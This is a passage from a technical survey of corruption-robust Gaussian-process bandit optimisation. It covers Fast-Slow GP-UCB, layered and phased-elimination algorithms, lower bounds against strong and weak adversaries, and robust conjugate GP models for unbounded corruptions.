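2. The slow learner evaluates the input with the highest upper bound, after doubling its multiplier for this choice. The fast learner gives each input a score, which is the smaller of the two learners' upper bounds, and evaluates the input with the highest score.
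3. Only the learner that made the choice adds the new reading to its data.
4. The algorithm checks whether the fast learner's upper bound is below the slow learner's lower bound at any input. If it is, the algorithm switches for good to GP-UCB with the known budget C, using all the data collected so far.

For both the score and the check, the algorithm uses undoubled bounds and keeps the tightest it has calculated for each input, so an upper bound can fall but never rise.

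**Why the slow learner sees little corruption.** A weak adversary fixes its falsifications before the algorithm picks a learner. Whatever it sets aside for the slow learner's next input enters that learner's data with probability 1/C. The expected total is therefore at most C · 1/C = 1. The actual total can be higher by chance, but Bogunovic and colleagues show that its variance is at most 2B₀, where B₀ is the limit on a single corruption. A standard inequality for sums of this kind then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the slow learner sees corruption of at most

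3 + B₀ ln(1/δ).

For B₀ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 6, whether C is 50 or 5,000. By the lemma, adding 6 to the slow learner's multiplier (with λ = 1) keeps its bounds valid. The full algorithm splits δ among five possible failures, which raises the amount added to 7.6. When C is less than 7.6, the slow learner's bounds are wider than those of GP-UCB with the known budget.

**How it restrains the fast learner.** In a corrupted search, the fast learner's bounds may be wrong. The slow learner rules out an input x when its upper bound at x is below its lower bound at some other input x′. The scores then keep the fast learner away from x, as in this example:

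| Input | Slow learner's bounds | Fast learner's upper bound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.30 to 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| x′ | 0.75 to 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The fast learner would choose x based on its own bounds alone, but its score for x is at most the slow learner's upper bound of 0.70. The score for x′ is at least 0.75 unless the fast learner's upper bound there is below the slow learner's lower bound. Step 4 checks for this case, so x′ has a higher score than x as long as the check has found nothing.

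The check can also reveal corruption. In an uncorrupted search, both learners' bounds contain f with high probability, so an upper bound from one cannot lie below a lower bound from the other. If it does, someone has almost certainly falsified readings.

The slow learner doubles its multiplier so that it evaluates poor inputs often enough to rule them out. Suppose the best value is 1 and another input has a true and predicted value of 0.5, with an upper bound of 0.99. Without the doubling, the slow learner chooses the best input and stops evaluating the poorer one, whose upper bound stays at 0.99. Showing that the best input is better than 0.99 may then take a very long time. Doubling the multiplier raises the poorer input's upper bound to 1.48, so the slow learner keeps evaluating it until this bound falls to about 1. The bound with the original multiplier is then about 0.75, which is low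 enough to rule the input out.

According to the proof, every remaining input after t slow rounds has a value within 80β√(γ_t/t) of the best, where β is the slow learner's multiplier. This bound is weak for searches of realistic length. With β = 8 and γ_t = 10, it takes about 45 million slow rounds to fall to 0.3. The constant 80 comes from the proof, and the algorithm may need far fewer rounds, but the 2020 paper reports no experiments on Fast-Slow GP-UCB that would settle this.

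Without corruption, regret is within a constant factor of the ordinary bound and does not depend on C. With corruption, the ordinary bound is multiplied by about C ln(T/δ). This factor comes from how often the fast learner chooses. With high probability, it chooses at most N = C ln(5T/δ) times between two consecutive choices by the slow learner, and in those rounds it can use only what the slow learner has already ruled out.

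### Layers for an unknown budget

Fast-Slow GP-UCB needs C to set the probability 1/C. If C is unknown, a layered version can cover many possible values at once. It runs about log₂T learners, called layers, and picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Any leftover probability goes to layer 1. Every layer uses the same multiplier, which allows for a small constant amount of corruption plus a term that grows very slowly with T.

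Layer ℓ is protected if 2^ℓ is at least C, by the same argument as for the slow learner. With T = 10,000 there are 14 layers. If C is 50, the lowest protected layer is layer 6, since 2⁶ = 64, and the algorithm picks it in about 156 rounds. The algorithm uses layers 1 to 5 in most rounds, and corruption may mislead any of them.

To limit the damage, each layer keeps a set of inputs that could still be the best. When a layer rules out an input, the algorithm also removes it from all lower layers, but never from higher ones. A mistake in layer 3 therefore cannot affect layer 6, while a correct elimination in layer 6 improves all the layers below it. If a layer has no inputs left, its bounds must have been wrong, and the algorithm uses the next higher layer that still has candidates. Lykouris and colleagues, who introduced this design for finitely many arms, describe it as a race in which the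 less robust layers finish first and the slower ones then confirm or correct their choice.

The table compares the three algorithms, treating B, B₀ and δ as constants and leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Must know C? | Regret bound without corruption | Regret bound with corruption C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB with wider bounds | Yes | C√(Tγ_T) + γ_T√T | C√(Tγ_T) + γ_T√T |
| Fast-Slow GP-UCB | Yes | γ_T√T | C·γ_T√T |
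| Layered version | No | γ_T√T | C·γ_T√T |

The last entry is larger than necessary. If there are N unprotected rounds between visits to the protected layer, that layer gets about T/N rounds, and the loss per round after its t-th visit shrinks like 1/√t. Summing 1/√t up to T/N and multiplying by N gives a total of about 2√(NT). Since N is proportional to C, the regret grows like √C. An intermediate step in the proof by Bogunovic and colleagues gives √C·γ_T√T plus a term proportional to C, but they then loosened this bound to get a simpler formula. With C = 100, the factor on the main term is 10 instead of 100. Fast-Slow GP-UCB does not get this improvement, because it may switch to GP-UCB with the known budget, whose bound contains C√(Tγ_T).

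### When the adversary sees which learner was picked

The guarantee for the widened GP-UCB also holds against a strong adversary, because the lemma's bound depends only on the corruption that enters the data. The other two algorithms rely on chance to keep corruption away from the protected learner, so an adversary who sees which learner the algorithm has picked can use the whole corruption budget on the slow rounds.

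In a small example of this damage, two unrelated settings are worth 0.9 and 0.7, there is no noise, λ = 1, β = 2 and the budget is C = 100. The slow learner then has a multiplier of 2 + 6 = 8, and the algorithm picks it once in a hundred rounds. Whenever the slow learner evaluates the better setting, the adversary lowers the reading by 1, from 0.9 to −0.1. It does so 100 times, which takes about 500 rounds with the slow learner, or about 50,000 rounds in all.

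By then, the slow learner's upper bound at the better setting is 0.697. The fast learner has uncorrupted data and would choose that setting on its own, but its score there is now at most 0.697 too. The other setting's score never falls below 0.7, so the fast learner chooses that one from then on. The adversary has no budget left, but the damage is permanent because the algorithm keeps the lowest upper bound it has calculated. In a search of a million rounds, the regret is about 190,000, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

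The check for corruption does not help here. It compares the fast learner's upper bounds with the slow learner's lower bounds, and an adversary who only lowers the slow learner's readings never pushes a lower bound above the true value. A weak adversary with the same budget would, on average, get only about one of its 100 falsifications into the slow learner's data.

A strong adversary is usually defined as one that sees the chosen input but not which learner chose it. It can often identify the learner anyway by computing what each would choose next, since the two choices will usually differ when the inputs are continuous. The layered version has the same weakness. The adversary may have to repeat the attack in several layers, but there are only about log₂T of them.

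### Unknown budgets and strong adversaries

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for linear functions that handles an unknown budget without a random draw. It runs in stages that double in length, and at the end of each stage it drops the options that look inferior. It widens its bounds by a guess at C, which starts high and halves each stage once it is below a cap of order √T. The algorithm is therefore most cautious at the beginning, when a mistake would affect most of the search.

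If the true budget C is larger than the current guess, the adversary can make the algorithm drop the best option. Suppose this first happens in a stage of length m. Ignoring the number of variables, the best remaining option is then worse by at most about C/m, because the adversary must spread its budget over m readings. The guess falls below C only near the end, when the remaining search is at most about C times as long as that stage. The extra loss is therefore of order C², on top of the regret for a known budget. This extra loss is small compared with T when C is well below √T, but above that level the bound is vacuous.

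No algorithm that does nearly as well as possible on uncorrupted data can avoid this threshold. Bogunovic and colleagues prove this using two options and no noise. Suppose a learner guarantees a regret of at most 1,000 over a million uncorrupted rounds. If the options are worth 0.25 and 0.125, it can choose the second at most 8,000 times. Now suppose the second option is worth 0.375, but a strong adversary lowers its reading by 0.25 each time the learner chooses it. The learner gets the same readings as before, so it still chooses the second option at most 8,000 times. The attack needs a budget of at most 2,000, twice the guaranteed regret, and the learner loses 0.125 in each of at least 992,000 rounds, for a total regret of at least 124,000.

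A learner who knew that the budget might be 2,000 would explore the second option for longer, and would accept a regret above 1,000 if the readings were true. A learner who doesn't know the budget must decide how much regret to accept without knowing whether the protection is necessary. Since the best uncorrupted regret here is of order √T, a budget of that order is enough to make regret grow linearly in T. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* contrasts this with the weak adversary, who needs a budget proportional to T for the same effect.

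The same paper shows that a learner can tolerate more corruption by accepting more regret on uncorrupted data. For K independent arms and an unknown budget, one of its algorithms has regret of order √(KT) + KC². Another runs versions of an elimination algorithm with different assumed budgets and learns which to follow, with expected regret of order √(KC)·T^(2/3). If T is a million and K and the constants are ignored, the bounds at C = 1 are about 1,000 and 10,000, so the first algorithm is better when there is little corruption. At C = 1,000, the first bound is about a million, which guarantees nothing, while the second is about 316,000.

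Results for more general problems follow a similar pattern. In linear contextual bandits, the available options change from round to round. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) weights each observation according to how uncertain the model is about the chosen option, and achieves regret close to the lower bounds for both known and unknown C. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) describes the state of the art for unknown C against an adversary who sees the action as regret of order d√T when C is at most √T, and linear regret when C is larger. Its own algorithm, for a weaker adversary, achieves d√T + d^(3/2)·C for unknown C. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) covers continuous functions restricted only by a limit on their steepness. Its algorithms handle both kinds of adversary with unknown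 C, but there is a gap between its upper and lower bounds on regret.

For Gaussian processes, the 2022 algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues handles a strong adversary but assumes that the budget C is known. They expected the staged approach from the linear case to extend to an unknown budget, but left the details open. Even for linear functions, the recent algorithm of Di and Gu assumes that C is known. A user of GP-UCB who is worried about a strong adversary can widen the confidence bounds using a guess Ĉ for the budget. The guarantee then holds for every true budget up to Ĉ, but the regret bound includes a corruption term of Ĉ√(Tγ_T) even if all the readings are uncorrupted.

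## Repeated sampling, and the damage no algorithm can avoid

In the regret bound for GP-UCB with widened confidence bounds, the corruption budget C multiplies √(Tγ_T), so each unit of corruption raises the bound more in a longer search. Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2020 that any algorithm's regret must grow at least in proportion to C, but left open whether it must also grow with the product C√(Tγ_T). Gupta and colleagues had already replaced a product with a sum for problems with finitely many arms. In 2022, Bogunovic and colleagues did the same for Gaussian processes, with an algorithm that samples each of a few inputs many times.

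### Why repeated readings are harder to corrupt

Suppose the learner samples a single input 99 times, with prior variance 1 and λ = 1, against an adversary with a budget of C = 5. The posterior mean at that input is the sum of the readings divided by 100, so the adversary can move it by at most 5/100 = 0.05, whether the whole budget goes into one reading or is spread over all 99.

The lemma behind the widened bounds limits the shift to at most Cσ. Here σ is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the limit is 0.5, ten times the true maximum. Replacing C with the Euclidean norm of the falsifications does not lower this limit in the worst case, because an adversary who falsifies one reading by 5 makes that norm 5 as well.

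The 2022 paper proves a second lemma for data with repeats. Let N be the total number of readings and n the number taken at the least-sampled input. For λ = 1,

shift ≤ C · (√N/n) · σ(x).

In the example, N = n = 99, so the limit is 5 × 0.1005 × 0.1, or about 0.05, almost exactly the true maximum.

The second lemma improves on the general lemma only when the learner uses few distinct inputs. If the learner takes n readings at each of m inputs, then N = mn and the factor √N/n equals √(m/n). With 20 inputs and 500 readings at each, the factor is 0.2. With 500 inputs and 20 readings at each, it is 5, and the general lemma gives the better limit.

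Bogunovic and colleagues write their posterior mean in an unusual form that replaces each reading with the average of all readings at the same input. The predictions don't change, because the ordinary formula already weights those readings equally. The protection therefore comes entirely from taking repeated readings at the same input.

### Robust GP Phased Elimination

The algorithm works in epochs, whose planned lengths L are 2, 4, 8 and so on. At first every input is active, meaning that it could still be the best. Each epoch has five steps:

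1. The algorithm plans L evaluations before taking any readings. For each one it picks the active input with the largest σ. It can do this in advance because σ depends on where the learner samples and not on what it reads.
2. While planning, it rarely updates σ. It waits until the determinant det(I + K/λ) of the planned inputs has grown by a factor η since the last update, and until then it keeps picking the same input.
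3. It raises the number of readings at any chosen input to at least a fraction ψ of L.
4. It takes all the readings and fits a GP to this epoch's data alone.
5. It drops every active input whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower bound, then doubles L. The bounds include the allowance for corruption from the second lemma.

The rule in step 2 produces longer runs of repeats as the search goes on. With λ = 1, picking an input n times in a row multiplies the determinant by 1 + nσ², where σ² is the variance before the first of these picks. If η = e (about 2.72), the algorithm moves on after two picks at an unexplored input, where σ² is 1, but stays at one input for 172 picks once the largest variance has fallen to 0.01.

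Rare switching also limits the number of distinct inputs. The information from the planned readings is half the logarithm of the determinant, so with η = e each switch requires at least half a unit of new information. The total cannot exceed γ_T, so an epoch has at most 2γ_T distinct inputs.

For step 3, the theory sets ψ = 1/(2γ_T), which is 1/40 here. In an epoch with a planned length of 4,096, every chosen input then gets at least 103 readings. The extra readings can roughly double the epoch's length.

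Planning a whole epoch in advance has two benefits. An adversary cannot use false readings to redirect the search until the epoch is over, whereas GP-UCB may change course after a single one. The inputs chosen for an epoch also do not depend on that epoch's readings, so narrower confidence bounds are valid, with a multiplier that does not contain √γ_T. The uncorrupted part of the regret therefore falls from γ_T√T to √(Tγ_T), up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the model to one epoch at a time wastes little data, because each epoch's planned length is greater than all the earlier ones combined.

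If the algorithm drops the true optimum, it cannot restore it later. The allowance for corruption in step 5 keeps the optimum active until the end with high probability, as long as the corruption does not exceed C, which the algorithm needs as an input.

### Adding C instead of multiplying by it

Ignoring logarithmic factors and treating B as a constant, the regret bound is

√(Tγ_T) + Cγ_T^{3/2}.

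The second term comes from comparing one epoch with the next. After an epoch of planned length L, σ is at most of order √(γ_T/L) at every active input. The total number of readings, N, is of order L, and the smallest number at any input, n, is at least L/(2γ_T), so the factor √N/n is of order γ_T/√L. The error from corruption is the product of C, σ and this factor, which is of order Cγ_T^{3/2}/L.

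Any input that survives the elimination can be worse than the best by about this much, on top of the error from noise. The next epoch has a planned length of 2L, so corruption adds about Cγ_T^{3/2} to its regret, whatever L is. Because the lengths double, there are at most log₂T epochs, and the total added regret hardly depends on T. In GP-UCB with wider bounds, the allowance for corruption stays at C in every round and only σ shrinks, so the added regret grows to C√(Tγ_T).

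To compare the two corruption terms, set all constants to 1 and take T = 10,000 and γ_T = 20.

| Budget C | Multiplicative term, C√(Tγ_T) | Additive term, Cγ_T^{3/2} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 447 | 89 |
| 5 | 2,236 | 447 |
| 22 | 9,839 | 1,968 |
| 50 | 22,361 | 4,472 |
| 112 | 50,088 | 10,018 |

If f ranges from 0 to 1, regret cannot exceed 10,000. The multiplicative bound is therefore uninformative once C reaches about 22, and the additive bound once C reaches about 112.

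The ratio of the two terms is √T/γ_T, which is 5 here. For the SE kernel, γ_T grows like a power of log T, so the additive term's advantage increases as the search gets longer. For the Matérn kernel, the additive term is smaller only when ν is greater than d/2. Below that, the multiplicative term is smaller, but the uncorrupted part of the 2020 bound already makes that bound vacuous.

Setting the constants to 1 favours the newer algorithm. With η = e and λ = 1, its proof gives a corruption term of about 237·log₂T·Cγ_T^{3/2}, while GP-UCB with wider bounds has about 3.4·C√(Tγ_T). If γ_T stayed at 20, the newer algorithm's term would become smaller only after nearly two billion rounds. Much of the constant 237 is probably slack in the proof, but repetition itself also needs many rounds before it helps much. With γ_T = 20 and a planned length of 4,096, √N/n can be as high as 0.88, hardly better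 than the general lemma. At a planned length of 65,536, it is at most 0.22.

### Tests on two small problems

In the 2022 experiments where several attacks defeated ordinary GP-UCB, Bogunovic and colleagues also compared phased elimination with robust GP-UCB, which has wider bounds. The synthetic function was a random draw from a GP with an SE kernel, on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot task had 100 candidate combinations of robot position and push duration. They ran each search for 50,000 rounds, used corruption budgets of 50 and 100 on both tasks, and averaged the results over 10 trials.

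Like robust GP-UCB, phased elimination withstood all five attacks on both tasks. By the end of its 13th epoch, it had narrowed the 100 inputs to one.

Robust GP-UCB had lower regret in most cases despite its weaker guarantee. The paper suggests two possible reasons. The 2020 analysis may be loose, so that robust GP-UCB has an additive bound that nobody has proved yet. Or the constants and logarithmic factors may outweigh the better growth rate in runs of this length, which fits the calculation above.

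Neither robust algorithm ran with the confidence bounds its theory requires, which were too wide to be practical. For robust GP-UCB, the experimenters cut the allowance for corruption to a tenth, so at C = 50 the multiplier grew by 5 instead of 50. An allowance of 5 guarantees protection only against a budget of 5. For phased elimination, they used 0.1·C/√N, which at C = 50 adds about 0.06 to a multiplier of 4 after 8,192 readings. They also set ψ to 0.5, which requires far more repetition than the theory does. The tests therefore show that these versions can withstand five particular attacks, but a better attack might still defeat them.

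In one variation that hints at this, the experimenters delayed the attack until phased elimination had dropped its first input, or until robust GP-UCB had enough data to rule one out. The results were similar except in two trials of phased elimination on the robot task, with C = 100 and the attack that reports −1 at the best five inputs. In both trials, the only remaining input was slightly worse than the best, and the algorithm could not return to inputs it had dropped.

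The searches averaged 500 readings per input, which made them far longer than most uses of Bayesian optimization allow. A laboratory whose experiments each take weeks might manage a few dozen in total, too few for the repeats to have much effect.

### Hiding a bump

Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved that some of the damage is unavoidable. Their proof uses an adversary that pushes every reading to zero until its budget runs out.

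In a simplified version of the argument, the possible settings fall into 100 regions. The function is zero everywhere except for a bump of height 0.1 in one region. There is no noise, and the learner knows all of this but not which region has the bump. Without an adversary, the learner can find the bump by taking one reading at the centre of each region, with a regret of at most 9.9.

Now suppose the adversary has a budget of 5, and the learner knows that too. Whenever the learner samples the bump, the adversary reports zero, which uses at most 0.1 of the budget. Samples anywhere else are already zero, so they use none of it. The learner therefore needs at least 50 readings in the right region before it can see anything but zeros. In 2,500 rounds it can take 50 readings in at most 50 regions. If the bump is in one of the other regions, the learner has seen only zeros, and at least 2,451 of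 its readings missed the bump at a regret of 0.1 each, for a total of at least 245.

More generally, let M be the number of places where the bump might be and a its height. The learner needs about C/a readings at one place to use up the adversary's budget C there, and each reading adds a to the regret if the bump is elsewhere. Checking one place thoroughly therefore adds about C to the regret, and checking all of them adds about CM.

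The norm bound B limits M, the number of possible places, because a narrow bump has a larger norm than a wide one of the same height. Lower bumps can be narrower, so more of them fit. M grows like (B/a)^(d/ν) for the Matérn kernel, but only like (log(B/a))^(d/2) for the SE kernel.

Cai and Scarlett choose the height so that the adversary's budget lasts for the whole search. They show that the values of all M functions at any single input add up to at most a constant times a. (Bumps in the SE family overlap slightly, because functions with a finite SE norm cannot be exactly zero over a whole region.) Hiding the bump for T rounds therefore uses about Ta/M of the budget, averaged over the family. If this average is at most C/4, the amount used can reach C for at most a quarter of the functions. For the rest, the adversary can report zeros in all T rounds.

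A deterministic learner that sees only zeros always samples the same sequence of inputs. Any given input is close to optimal for at most one function in the family, so for all but one of the functions that the adversary can hide, the regret is of order Ta. Setting Ta equal to CM, up to a constant, and solving for a gives the two results:

- For the SE kernel, regret is at least of order C(log T)^(d/2).
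- For the Matérn kernel, regret is at least of order C^(ν/(d+ν)) · T^(d/(d+ν)).

Both bounds require C to be at least a constant and smaller than T by a factor of some power of T. They hold even without noise and even if the learner knows C. With two settings and ν = 5/2, the Matérn bound is C^0.56 · T^0.44. So no deterministic algorithm for these kernels can achieve a corruption term of C alone.

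### Random choices and the two kinds of adversary

Cai and Scarlett restrict the theorem to deterministic algorithms because they use a weak adversary's budget, which matches a strong adversary's only when the adversary can predict the next input. If the learner chooses at random, a weak adversary has to flatten the whole bump in every round, wherever the learner samples. In the example with 100 regions, this uses up the budget of 5 after 50 rounds and forces a regret of only about 5, close to the minimum of order C that applies to every algorithm.

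The lower bound also holds for randomized algorithms when the adversary is strong. A randomized learner can be treated as making all its random draws before the search starts. Its behaviour is then deterministic for each set of draws, so the adversary can hide most of the functions with the same amount of corruption as before. Averaging over the draws shows that some function has an expected regret of the same order. The lower bound therefore applies to the setting of phased elimination, where the adversary sees each input before choosing the corruption.

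Against a weak adversary, even a small amount of randomness in an elimination algorithm can help. The linear algorithm of Liu and colleagues also works in epochs of doubling length, but it draws each input at random according to the planned frequencies. Earlier elimination algorithms fixed only the number of readings at each input, as does Robust GP Phased Elimination, so a user could take the readings in a predictable order. The random draws give Liu and colleagues' algorithm its advantage over deterministic ones under the weak budget.

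### The remaining gap

The table compares the corruption terms, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors that do not depend on d.

| Kernel | Lower bound | Robust GP-UCB | Phased elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Cd | C√(Td) | Cd^(3/2) |
| SE | C(log T)^(d/2) | C√(T(log T)^d) | C(log T)^(3d/2) |
| Matérn | C^(ν/(d+ν)) · T^(d/(d+ν)) | C·T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) | C·T^(3d/(4ν+2d)) |

For the SE kernel, phased elimination removed the √T, leaving only a difference between two powers of log T. With two settings and T = 10,000, these powers are about 9 and 780, so the difference can still be large in practice. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, two settings, T = 10,000 and C = 50, the three entries are about 530, 18,600 and 2,600.

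Bogunovic and colleagues left open how far Cγ_T^{3/2} could be improved. One step in their proof is looser than it needs to be, because it lets the adversary use the full budget at every input at once. Let c_i be the sum of the falsifications at input i and n_i the number of readings there. With λ = 1, applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to these sums gives

shift ≤ σ(x) · √(Σ c_i²/n_i) ≤ (C/√n) · σ(x),

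where the last step uses the fact that the |c_i| together add up to at most C. The factor √N/n becomes 1/√n. With γ_T = 20 and a planned length of 4,096, it falls from as much as 0.88 to 0.10.

If the algorithm uses these narrower bounds, the rest of the proof still holds and the corruption term drops to Cγ_T. For the linear kernel, this is Cd up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. In the Matérn example, the term is about 700, compared with a lower bound of about 530. The upper and lower bounds still differ for larger budgets and, for the SE kernel, in the power of log T.

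*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) obtains a similar term without repeated readings. It extends the weighting method of He and colleagues from linear functions to general classes of functions. The algorithm gives less weight to a reading if the model was very uncertain at that input when the reading was taken. Such a reading has few others nearby, so falsifying it would change the predictions most.

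The resulting regret is of order √(T·dim·ln N) + C·dim, where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely and dim is the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a function's values at the earlier inputs never determine its value at the next one. For d-dimensional linear functions, it is about d.

For functions with a bounded RKHS norm, *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (2021) shows that the eluder dimension equals a variant of the information gain up to constant factors. This variant is roughly the number of readings after which the average reading gives less than a fixed amount of information. For the SE kernel it grows like a power of log T, so the corruption term again contains no √T. The bound is worse for rougher functions, because both dim and ln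 N can grow like powers of T.

### Linear functions and changing rewards

For linear functions, the best possible rates are now known up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound of dC against a strong adversary comes from a problem with d unrelated options. It works like the hidden bump with M = d, because the learner has to use up the adversary's budget at each option separately. He et al. matched this bound for a fixed linear function in 2022.

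In October 2026, Di and Gu proved the same for a harder problem, in which an adversary also changes the true reward function from round to round. Regret is then the learner's shortfall from the best single option over the whole search. Unlike corruption, which affects only what the learner sees, these changes alter the real rewards and so count towards the regret.

Di and Gu avoid dividing readings by the probability of the draw, so that a strong adversary cannot exploit rare draws. Their algorithm assigns each option a number called a radius, which never decreases and controls how much a reading can affect the estimates. For K options in d dimensions, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors.

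The previous best bound, by Liu and colleagues, was √(d³T) + dC. For a general continuous set of options, the new algorithm reduces this to d√T + dC, so with 100 variables the first term is ten times smaller. But it has to replace the continuous set with a fine grid whose size grows exponentially with d. Finding an efficient algorithm with the same regret is still an open problem.

These rates assume that the learner knows the budget C. In the earlier example, where the learner had two options and did not know C, the adversary needed a budget of about twice the regret guaranteed on uncorrupted data. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) points out that in linear problems with d variables, a budget of about 1/d of that regret is enough. A learner with more options has to divide its exploration among them, so the adversary can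 hide the least explored option with less total corruption.

For kernels, two papers from May 2026 study rewards that change from round to round, but without a corruption budget. *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits* (2026) shows that for the SE and Matérn kernels, the learner can do as well as with a fixed function, up to logarithmic factors. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits* (2026) gives an algorithm that reserves a fraction of its rounds for exploration. It plans these rounds by repeatedly picking the most uncertain input, as phased elimination does. In the remaining rounds, it picks inputs at random, favouring those with high estimated rewards.

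## Rare observations that are wrong by any amount

A single reading from a broken sensor can exceed a corruption budget. If edge quality runs from 0 to 1 and the camera once reports 1,000, the budget C has to be at least 999, and GP-UCB with confidence bounds wide enough to cover that error has no useful guarantee.

An ordinary GP has no defence of its own. When a reading y_c arrives at setting x_c, the posterior mean changes to

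μ_new(x) = μ(x) + [cov(x, x_c) / (σ²(x_c) + λ)] · (y_c − μ(x_c)),

where cov(x, x_c) is the covariance between the two settings given the earlier data. The fraction depends on where the learner samples and not on what it reads, so the mean moves in proportion to the error, without limit. More data only makes the fraction smaller. After 99 correct readings at one setting, with λ = 1, a hundredth reading that is too high by 1,000 still raises the mean there by 9.9.

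If the false 1,000 is the first reading at a setting whose true value is 0.3, GP-UCB with β = 2 samples that setting about 600 more times before it tries an unrelated, untested setting.

### Limiting the number of false readings

Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch removed the limit on the size of corruptions in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, first posted in November 2025. Under their frequency-limited corruption, the adversary sees the chosen input and may then replace the observation with any value, but in at most T_c of the T rounds.

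They adapted it from Peter Huber's contamination model, in which each observation has a small fixed probability of coming from an arbitrary other source. With a probability of 1%, about 100 of 10,000 readings are false, and the number grows in proportion to T. These false readings occur at random, whereas a frequency-limited adversary can save its falsifications for readings near the best peak. For finite-arm bandits, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites two 2024 papers, by Mathieu and colleagues and by Agrawal and colleagues, that analyse random contamination of unlimited size and give asymptotically optimal algorithms.

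### Giving implausible readings less weight

The algorithms of Ezzerg and colleagues replace the ordinary GP with a robust conjugate GP, which Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch introduced in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* (2023). Each reading gets a weight v between 0 and 1 that falls as the reading departs from a reference value, the centre g(x). "Conjugate" means that the posterior still has an exact formula:

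μᴿ(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λJ)⁻¹ (y_t − m)

σᴿ(x)² = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λJ)⁻¹ k_t(x)

J is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/v_i², so a reading with weight 0.1 counts as if its noise variance were 100 times larger. The column m has entries 2λ · d(ln v_i)/dy_i, which correct for the weight's dependence on the reading.

In the original version, any departure from the centre costs some weight. If the centre is far from the true function, the model discounts good data and learns more slowly than an ordinary GP. Ezzerg and colleagues therefore gave the weight a flat top, or plateau. With r = y − g(x),

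v = 1 if |r| ≤ L, and v = 1/√(1 + (|r| − L)²/s²) otherwise.

L is the plateau's half-width, and s sets how fast the weight falls beyond it. When every reading is on the plateau, all the weights are 1, so J is the identity matrix. The weights are also constant there, so m is zero. Both formulas then reduce to those of an ordinary GP.

The table shows how a single reading affects the prediction at the same setting, for a prior variance of 1, λ = 1, g = 0, L = 2 and s = 1.

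| Reading | Ordinary mean | Robust mean | Ordinary σ | Robust σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

After the reading of 1,000, the robust model is almost as uncertain about the setting as if nobody had tried it. The most damaging corrupted reading is now a moderate one. A reading of 2.6, just outside the plateau, raises the robust mean by 1.48, more than any other value would.

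The weight can be asymmetric. Altamirano and colleagues point out that a user who expects failures only to lower the reading can discount only downward departures.

### A fixed centre or a moving one

False readings on or near the plateau still move the prediction, so the confidence bounds have to be wider too. If every true reading is on the plateau, the robust mean differs from the mean of an ordinary GP fitted only to the true readings by at most

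A · √T_c · σ_uc(x),

where σ_uc is the standard deviation of that second GP. Each false reading now has a limited pull, and the Euclidean norm of T_c limited pulls grows like √T_c. The constant A increases with the half-width L and with the distance between the centre and the mean of the true data. With the settings in the table and no other data, it is about 3, twice the largest shift that one reading can actually cause.

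Ezzerg and colleagues propose two algorithms. Both evaluate the input with the highest value of μᴿ + (β + A√T_c)σ_uc, but they choose the centre, μᴿ, differently.

FC-RCGP-UCB fixes the centre at zero. To keep uncorrupted readings on the plateau, it sets L to the largest possible value of |f| plus a high-probability limit on the noise. If |f| is at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the search lasts 10,000 rounds, L is about 1.5. If an adversary then reports 0.6 where f is 0.9, the false reading is well inside the plateau and keeps its full weight, so only the wider bounds protect against it.

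A narrower plateau would catch more false readings, but its centre would have to follow the function. For ordinary regression, Laplante and colleagues recommended in 2025 using the model's own posterior mean as the centre. This is risky in a search with an adversary. Suppose the half-width is 0.4 and a few early false readings pull the centre at the best setting from 0.9 to 0.3. True readings of 0.9 then fall outside the plateau and lose weight, while further false readings near 0.3 get full weight.

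A2-RCGP-UCB, the adaptive algorithm, avoids this by keeping two models. The anchor model's centre is fixed at zero, and its posterior mean is the centre of the second model, which chooses the inputs. An adversary can move the anchor's mean only within the limit above. The second model's plateau is as wide as the anchor's confidence bounds plus the noise limit, so the true readings stay on it. But the anchor's bounds widen with √T_c, which widens the plateau and so increases A.

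### How many false readings the theorems allow

If T_c = 0, both algorithms have the same regret bound as GP-UCB. Ezzerg and colleagues call this zero-cost robustness, but it holds only if the user sets T_c to zero. A user who allows for ten false readings gets wider bounds even if none occur.

For the SE kernel with T_c above zero, and ignoring logarithmic factors throughout, the fixed-centre multiplier grows like √T_c. The sum of the widths grows like √(T·T_c), because σ_uc does not shrink in rounds with false readings. Their product grows like T_c√T, which is smaller than T when T_c is below √T.

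The learner cannot calculate σ_uc, however, because it doesn't know which readings are false. The proof replaces it with the observable σᴿ multiplied by a safety factor,

Ψ = √(1 + a + a²), with a = T_c/λ for k(x, x) = 1.

This factor grows in proportion to T_c. It appears once in the fixed-centre bound and twice in the adaptive bound, because in the adaptive case it also widens the plateau.

| | Fixed centre | Adaptive centre |
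|---|---|---|
| Regret if σ_uc were known | T_c√T | T_c^(3/2)·√T |
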